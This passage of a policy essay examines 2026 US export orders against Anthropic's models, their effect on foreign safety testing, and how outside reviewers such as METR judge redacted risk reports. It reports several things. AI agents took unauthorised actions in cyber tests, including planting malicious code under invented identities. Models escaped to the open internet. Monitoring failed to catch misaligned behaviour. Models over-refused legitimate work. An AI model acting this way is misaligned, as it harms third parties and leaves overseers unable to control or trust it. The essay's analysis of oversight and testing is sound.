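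The order also treated remote use as an export. Users send Fable 5 questions and get answers over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had advised companies about similar services three times and reassured them each time.

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a company that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. In January 2011, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS added that a foreign employee who maintains a provider's servers does not thereby receive a deemed export of what customers store on them. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to people who run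 an application online without downloading it, and found that this involved no export of software.

These opinions protect AI developers less than the industry seems to have assumed. In the 2009 case, the customers brought their own data or programs, and the provider couldn't see what they ran. An AI developer's product generates new text for the customer, and some of that text could itself be controlled technology. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it noted that "there may be export of technology in this context". It had also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and that the limits on US persons' support for weapons work also apply to cloud providers.

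Still, an argument about particular answers doesn't justify a ban on all access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks a control on the weights would have the firmest legal footing, since they are the technology itself. But such a control wouldn't affect ordinary users; it would mainly affect foreign engineers at Anthropic, including some who might be needed to fix the problem. The department could arguably control dangerous answers, but to ban every foreigner from asking anything, it would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

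Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines what counts as a "release" of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But if the possibility of laboriously reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an ordinary chat a release.

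The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the publication exclusion because so many people were using Fable 5. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic had made only the model's answers available, not the model itself. It would have been much stronger if the company had posted the weights on an open website. Publishing is, oddly, less restricted under the EAR than controlled sharing, and this appears to be true for whole models too.

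Congress had apparently assumed that BIS lacked power over remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau that power, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter. It looks doubtful that access is an export, and even more doubtful that it is an export to every foreigner.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government had earlier tried a more conventional approach, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule put model weights on the control list and set new limits on chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American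 innovation".

| | Rule of January 2025 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read it | Everyone | Anthropic, until the press obtained a copy |
| Who had to comply | Any company with covered weights | Anthropic |
| What it controlled | Model weights | Two models and any access to them |
| Effect on a foreign tester working over the internet | None from the control on weights | No access without a licence |
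| Did the government enforce it? | No | Yes, for 18 days |

The abandoned rule would have restricted outside evaluation much less, because foreign reviewers seldom need a copy of the weights and developers would have known from the published text which transfers needed permission. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still do something similar by publishing a control in a category that the EAR reserve for newly identified technology. Developers would then at least know what technical threshold worries the government.

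### The lawsuit and Kessler's testimony

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the directive, TNW (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some trade restrictions.

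Legion dropped the case once access came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic never sued over the order. That was sensible for a company that wanted its product back within weeks, but it left the order's legal theory intact for the government to use in its next letter.

At a House budget hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order. Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications get. That may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't answer the House members' question about the emerging-technology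 power.

When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Under Secretary Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong but not enough for such a dangerous underlying model. CAISI had stopped publishing most of its work by then, so outsiders have only one sentence from Anthropic and one from Kessler as evidence.

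Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards. A private letter to one company is a strange way to start setting such standards, and his remark about tools makes the process sound much less voluntary.

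### What the order did to outside scrutiny

The order cut off people who find and fix weaknesses. For two weeks Anthropic couldn't lawfully let its foreign employees use either model, even to work on the flaw that had led to the order. Foreign staff already posed a deemed-export problem in dangerous-capability evaluations. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* observes that their status matters far more if the government controls access itself. Restricting which transcripts they see would then no longer be enough, and a company would have to restrict which employees can use the model.

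Foreign institutes lost access too. UK AISI, the US government and private groups had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that defeats them across a wide range of tasks. After 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let UK AISI check the repair. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and had to withdraw it within days.

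The exemption of 26 June didn't help the institutes, because the approved organisations were all American. A foreign engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while a British government specialist whose job was to test it could not. Developers have asked for a similar way of approving foreigners through their employer in safety testing, but officials had not applied it to safety testers.

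The next order might do more lasting harm to foreign scrutiny. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic's revised privacy policy lets it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, the company could comply with a similar order by blocking only foreign nationals. American customers would keep their service, which would remove much of the pressure that ended the June order in 18 days.

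The public also didn't get a settled account of the reasons. The stated concern in the letter, which the press published, was diversion to foreign military intelligence. The official who talked to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Sacks blamed Anthropic's refusal to deal with the reported weakness. These explanations are compatible, but the first calls for restrictions on certain countries, the second for a few weeks' delay for everybody, and the third for a repair. Without the evaluations that the House members asked for, outsiders cannot tell which explanation drove the decision, or whether the same concern applied to other companies' models.

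### Whether the order discourages disclosure

Before June, a developer that invited outsiders to attack its safeguards risked embarrassment and some extra work. Now a single finding, if passed to the right official, could force its best product off the market. Anthropic warned in its statement that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since no company can make a model whose safeguards nobody will ever get around. That is probably an exaggeration, but developers do have a new reason to limit outside testing. A cautious developer might use fewer outside testers, or make them promise to report only to the company.

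Disclosing a model's abilities carries a similar risk. Anthropic had publicly described Mythos's hacking ability for months, and Mayer Brown found the factual basis for the government's fear in that kind of public reporting. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought this on itself: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." A rival's lawyer could conclude that putting less about dangerous abilities in a model report leaves officials less to cite.

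Some researchers outside the companies may keep quiet about a modest flaw if reporting it could cut off millions of users and draw the researchers into a political fight. Others might be more eager to report flaws, since a company would benefit if the government shut down a competitor's model. Neither effect would produce the steady flow of ordinary bug reports that makes software safer.

There is little evidence so far that any of this has happened. Anthropic responded to the order by opening a channel for security researchers to report weaknesses in Fable 5 and promising to tell the government quickly about significant ones. It also published a fairly detailed account of the episode. In September it released a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, which a company intent on hiding bad news would be unlikely to do.

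But Anthropic is a single, unusual case. It had to show the Commerce Department that it was cooperating, and a commitment to report malicious activity was one of the conditions for getting its models back. Most of the new disclosure goes to the company or the government, where the public can't read it. Nobody seems to have compared model reports from before and after June to see whether developers now describe fewer weaknesses. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators suggest that developers have reacted in another way, by making their models refuse too much. They mention that a company attacked by OpenAI's escaped agents in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

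An agreed scale of severity would make disclosure less risky for developers, who could then predict the consequences of a given finding. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft one. It scores a way around a model's safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Under the last criterion, publishing a technique raises its severity score because it makes the technique easier to find. That is fair as a measure of danger, but it gives researchers another reason to report privately.

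The scale would bind the companies but not the government. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that Washington has no standard process for judging reported flaws and no proportionate remedies for them. The five senators asked the administration how it will distinguish an isolated weakness from an unacceptable danger, and whether independent experts may take part in the testing. Until officials answer the first question, developers can't know which findings are safe to share.

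### Foreign evaluators after June

The heads and staff of several national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the American restrictions had caused unease and that delegates wanted the US government to share relevant information before taking such a step again. Kim Myuhng-joo, who runs the South Korean institute, worried that tighter American and Chinese controls would leave other countries behind.

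UK AISI and CAISI continued to cooperate, publishing their joint report on Kimi K3 that same month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses the report and concludes that access to the leading American models has become a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days, even from allies. Kimi K3 differs because its developer planned to release the weights, and any institute can test public weights without permission.

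Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI before release, though comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

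| Evaluator | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Published an evaluation in April |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | Tested the safeguards before release |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5 | Tested it, and reported unauthorised actions in August |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 | None before release, according to the Financial Times |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | Began testing in September, after months of talks |
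| ENISA | Mythos 5.1 | None as of September |

British officials suspected that American companies were turning protectionist to please the Trump administration. The suspicion is plausible because Anthropic had promised in June to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and the terms of that promise are secret. But nobody has produced an instruction or request from Washington, and Anthropic had not explained itself when the story broke.

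The rest of the evidence is mixed. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that OpenAI gave UK AISI its GPT-6 Astra model for testing before release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), so there was evidently no general American ban on British testing. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. That restriction does not by itself explain why the institute was denied access, because it had tested Mythos 5 under a similar one.

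The results of those tests may be another reason. A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber-test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to get it approved. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had switched on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect normal use. Anthropic acknowledged failures in the security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment.

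Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that pause, because of American pressure, because it was unhappy with the British findings, or simply because of scheduling. The pause is the most innocent explanation and fits the dates, but it doesn't explain why American testers got the model. Anthropic could easily resolve the question by stating its reason.

Outsiders had good reason to check Anthropic's own assessment, which found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. The institute that had documented the older model's misbehaviour was the natural body to test whether the new one had improved. Whatever the reason for the gap, the institute couldn't do so while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. In September 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had described giving government researchers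 models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and had changed its defences because of what they found.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The British institute also publishes more, and American readers currently learn more from it than from their own government about how well American models can hack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested them with safeguards off and disclosed that a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

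That arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute which waits for developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make testing mandatory. Britain could pass such a law, but it couldn't make an American company break an American export order. A standing licence for named foreign institutes would do more to protect their work. The Commerce Department has already drawn up a list for the annex of 26 June, so it could draw up one for these institutes.

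### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Under the draft, a foreign institute could therefore keep testing a restricted Chinese model over the internet. BIS had made the same distinction in its cloud opinions, but Lutnick departed from it in June.

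The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, much as the EAR's publication exclusion does. Foreign evaluators could therefore keep studying the Chinese model weights they already have. Their access to new releases is less certain, because open-source exports of restricted technology would need a licence, as the H5N1 manuscript did in the Netherlands, although the Chinese licence would be a simplified one. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

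The Chinese commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. If it applies the simplified licence generously, testers outside China will notice little change. Otherwise, they could lose early access to new open weights, which the US government cannot cut off by letter.

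## Outside reviewers who read what the public cannot

Since October 2025, the nonprofit METR has read unpublished versions of Anthropic's safety reports and told the public whether the missing parts matter. OpenAI made similar arrangements with outside reviewers in November 2026. These arrangements let an outsider examine dangerous or secret evidence without anyone publishing it. Readers no longer depend on the developer alone, but they have to trust a reviewer whom the developer chose and who sees only what the developer allows.

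### How much access a reviewer gets

A reviewer's opinion is of little use without enough access to support it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 proposal, treats model access, information about the model, and time as separate matters.

With black-box access, a reviewer can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the reviewer inspect the whole model and train it further. A black-box test can still find dangerous knowledge if the developer switches off the filters and supplies a version that doesn't refuse, but its results can't support as much confidence as tests with deeper access.

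The information outside reviewers receive can include the training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. The time they get before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time a reviewer can run tests it has already built, but can hardly design new ones or work out why a result looks odd.

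The proposal combines model access and information into three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might do for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with much greater abilities than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

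The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, so the researchers offer these levels as an interpretation.

With deeper access, a reviewer is less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous ability. But deeper access also creates risks for the developer. A reviewer can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A malicious reviewer could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack. The proposal's remedies come from other industries and include accounts that expire, logs of every file opened and reading rooms on the company's premises. Reading rooms are probably the best remedy for transcripts about weapons, since the reviewer never takes a copy away.

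METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit the three levels well, because METR has often seen a lot of unpublished information but done little or no new testing of the model for the review.

### Four criteria for judging redactions

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one from METR.

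For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an unredacted draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. Staff answered further questions in writing and in interviews, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions using four criteria. METR used the same criteria in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6.

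| Criterion | What METR judges | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information the company removed, and how much | Fairly small cuts about training, differences between models and internal research, all marked | Five passages, each with a footnote |
| Justification | Whether the stated reasons are sound | Yes: misuse and commercial sensitivity | Mostly, but a "public safety" label should also have mentioned operational security |
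| Balance | Whether the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing | Reasonable | Reasonable, although part of one passage could be public |
| Materiality | Whether the removed text matters to METR's disagreements with the report | Some estimates and details about differences between models mattered to METR's assessment | No large influence on METR's conclusions |

In 2025, METR confirmed for readers that Anthropic had marked every cut in the text. STREAM similarly allows an independent party to vouch for withheld details.

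The 2025 review also got readers a little more information. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about the differences between models. The final version disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computing behind Opus 4, but not the estimate itself. METR agreed that the report's conclusion also held for Opus 4.1, but it based this on redacted information, so readers have to trust its judgment on that point.

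These criteria have a large gap because they cover only text removed from the report, and a company can leave an awkward fact out from the start. In March 2026 Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, some of them with information that isn't in the report. METR withdrew or softened several objections because of the answers, but it did not judge whether Anthropic should have published that information. METR did disclose Anthropic's admission that an experiment in its published results had methodological problems and probably overstated what the model could do. That admission was not in the report, even in the redacted passages.

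In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether its models could automate research, and objected more to the published argument than to anything withheld from the public. It judged the evidence inadequate and, from that evidence alone, would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of a summary would have been unlikely to notice.

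Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. Publishing both is a good habit, because reviewers often send a company their objections in draft, and the company fixes some of the problems before anyone else sees the report. METR's first review began with 6 significant and 17 minor issues and ended with 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Fixing problems is a benefit of review, but readers who see only the last version may think better of the company's judgment than they should.

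### One statement for four companies

METR's largest review covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning, along with unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission.

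METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR calls a statement "qualified" when redactions do matter. Accountants use the same word when they approve a company's accounts with a stated reservation.

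A one-sentence statement is easy to compare across reports, and a company can hardly object that it reveals a secret. But the reviewer decides what counts as "important". METR admits that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mention these removals because its conclusions stood without those details. A reader who weighed the evidence differently might have wanted them.

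The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was progress, because METR had needed a company's approval for some of its reports under earlier arrangements.

A company could also stop bad news by silently leaving the project, which it could do for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and nobody outside can tell whether a fifth began and left. If unflattering drafts make companies leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is.

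METR is unusually frank about how depending on the companies' goodwill affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Each choice is reasonable, but together they mean that a favorable statement from METR may reflect some politeness as well as the evidence.

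### The October 2026 review

In METR's two earlier reviews of Anthropic's redactions, the hidden text either mattered little or supported the company's conclusion. This changed with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

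The three reviewers told the public which conclusion the hidden examples supported without describing them, which is the purpose of having outsiders read secret evidence. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

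Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. During Anthropic's checks, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and points of method but no conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic but is weaker evidence in favor of the arrangement, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published. If Anthropic had vetoed this one, the public might never have learned that it existed. Reviewers who know a company can block publication may also soften their criticism before anyone asks them to.

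The review was also fairly light. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could catch differences between it and the public version, but not facts missing from both. If companies learn that candid examples in the internal version lead to public criticism, they may make that version less candid. Giving reviewers access to the records behind the report would protect against this.

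Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they show what monitoring fails to catch and could help someone evade it. But Anthropic could still have told readers in general terms how far the examples count against it, as the reviewers did in public.

### A published conclusion without most of its evidence

Two weeks later METR published the results of a longer stay at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

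METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a very different statement from the one for the four companies. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

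METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are therefore a greater loss to readers than they would be if the evidence were clear, because another expert might have interpreted it differently, and no other expert outside the company can examine it.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

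A public report can also be worded more reassuringly than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultancy's blog post, compares the two August versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the real figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence may be true, but it omits how close the estimate was to 2, and no visible redaction shows readers that the uncertainty was left out.

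Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. The letter doesn't mention export law. Even a parliamentary committee therefore has to take the reviewer's word on a subject that doesn't involve instructions for making weapons.

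### The terms for resident reviewers

The newest arrangements put reviewers inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the argument, since it was preparing to sell or supply embedded evaluation. But the point about timing is sound, because a reviewer who arrives just before release will not have seen how the company trained the model or used it internally.

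Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The company compared the role to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

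On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Each organisation gets the internal material it needs for its agreed topic, which may include models at different stages of training, source code, training data and conversations with staff. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

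The Apollo agreement is the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something that an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

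| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's report | The internal report | Veto, and redaction of any part; Anthropic used neither |
| METR's four-company report | Internal models and selected unpublished information | Silent exit, and approval of each non-public fact; no approval of the whole report |
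| METR's resident team at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Material for an agreed set of questions | Redaction of confidential information, though not for being unfavourable; requests for delay |

Anthropic's terms give wider access, and OpenAI's terms for Apollo are more explicit about what counts as a bad reason for a redaction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of reviewers but objects that the agreements fall short of that promise. The shortfall matters because a company that agrees on a topic with a reviewer knows where the reviewer won't look. But a narrow question can get a definite answer, whereas a small team with broad access to a large company may spend months finding the right documents.

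The loss of the veto may change less than it seems. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence without blocking the report. The effect will depend largely on how strictly the company interprets "narrow" in future. The company can also block a report indefinitely if it can keep renewing a request for delay. Judge Fletcher's condition in *Bernstein*, a short delay fixed in advance, would suit these contracts too.

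The reviewer's right to report that something is missing is probably the most valuable term in these agreements. METR's terms with Anthropic allow METR to disclose that the company made redactions and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Under such terms, a company that hides the main evidence cannot stop the reviewer from saying so publicly.

### Who chooses the reviewers and who can check them

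All of these reviewers work at the company's invitation. A developer that expects a bad report can choose a friendlier reviewer next time or stop inviting anyone, and the temptation to do so grows as its models become more dangerous. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, so Anthropic's comparison with banking makes these reviewers look slightly more independent than they are.

Payment makes the dependence worse in some cases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no money for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors pay its costs. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding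 its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, but that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, and it could help set up a pool with other developers before any law requires one.

An outside reviewer's independence can be doubtful even when the reviewer is unpaid. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Its work may well make the models safer, but it is better seen as technical help for OpenAI than as a check on OpenAI.

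Reviewers also have no agreed standard to apply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgment. METR's reviews partly support this. Its reviewers repeatedly agreed with a conclusion while finding the evidence for it weak, and a different reviewer could have emphasized either the agreement or the weak evidence. The objection is weaker for a biological benchmark with an answer key and a score, where a reviewer can check the grading and the human baseline against a standard like STREAM.

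A reviewer who holds several companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by code names. This protects the companies, but few of a reviewer's colleagues can then question their judgment. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. Attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, and in May they had probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Weapons-related transcripts would be far more attractive to attackers, which is another reason to read them on the company's premises.

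### Whether reviewers have examined CBRN evidence

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports have not covered CBRN evidence. In its first review, METR noted that the sabotage report did not address helping novices make biological weapons. The August 2026 report does cover chemical and biological weapons, and the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for novel ones. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October and the automated-research section in November, but its publication list had no review of the weapons section by then. This division of labour is sensible because METR specialises in loss of control, but someone else has to review the weapons evidence.

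Outsiders have done some related work. MCNAIR's critique of Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological weapons is the clearest case of an outside body reviewing such a judgment. In October 2025, METR described its advice to OpenAI on the safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model with public weights, but advising on a method is different from reading the results and ruling on redactions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of hacking and of whether the model could plan laboratory work. Those testers ran their own tests, so the public learned something about the model but little about how OpenAI judged its own evidence. SecureBio, which Anthropic now names among its evaluators, has the biological expertise for a full review.

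Few organisations have the expertise to review CBRN evaluations. A reviewer needs to know what a competent attacker would find difficult, and to understand elicitation well enough to tell whether a low score is evidence that the model lacks the capability. Many of the people who know the biology have worked for governments or already advise the developers. SecureBio wrote some of the tests that developers use, so it would sometimes have to review results from its own questions, a conflict that is manageable if SecureBio discloses it.

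Export law further shrinks the pool of possible reviewers, since a foreign reviewer needs the same permissions as the developer's foreign staff. Broad access makes this harder to manage, because nobody can guarantee that a reviewer who may open any folder won't open one containing controlled information. A company could apply for licences in advance or, more quickly, keep foreign reviewers out of the weapons evaluations. There is no public case of export law keeping a particular reviewer out, and METR's work gives little evidence either way, because the topics it covers seldom require controlled weapons information.

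METR's four criteria would also give different results for weapons evaluations. Most of the March redactions protected intellectual property, and METR could easily agree to them because they hardly affected its conclusions. In a biological evaluation, the most hazardous transcript is often the most important evidence, so a reviewer would regularly have to find a redaction both justified and material. Readers would then depend on the reviewer for the report's central point, and it would not help them much to be told only that the redactions were reasonable.

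The October finding suggests a better statement. A biological reviewer could disclose that the withheld transcripts made the model look more capable, or its safeguards weaker, than the public version did, and that the difference was large enough to change the risk level. Attackers would learn no method from this, and no topic if the reviewer left out the sub-field. They might still learn that the model is worth trying, so the reviewer might have to delay the disclosure until the developer had strengthened the safeguards.

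## Technical ways to check results without revealing the test

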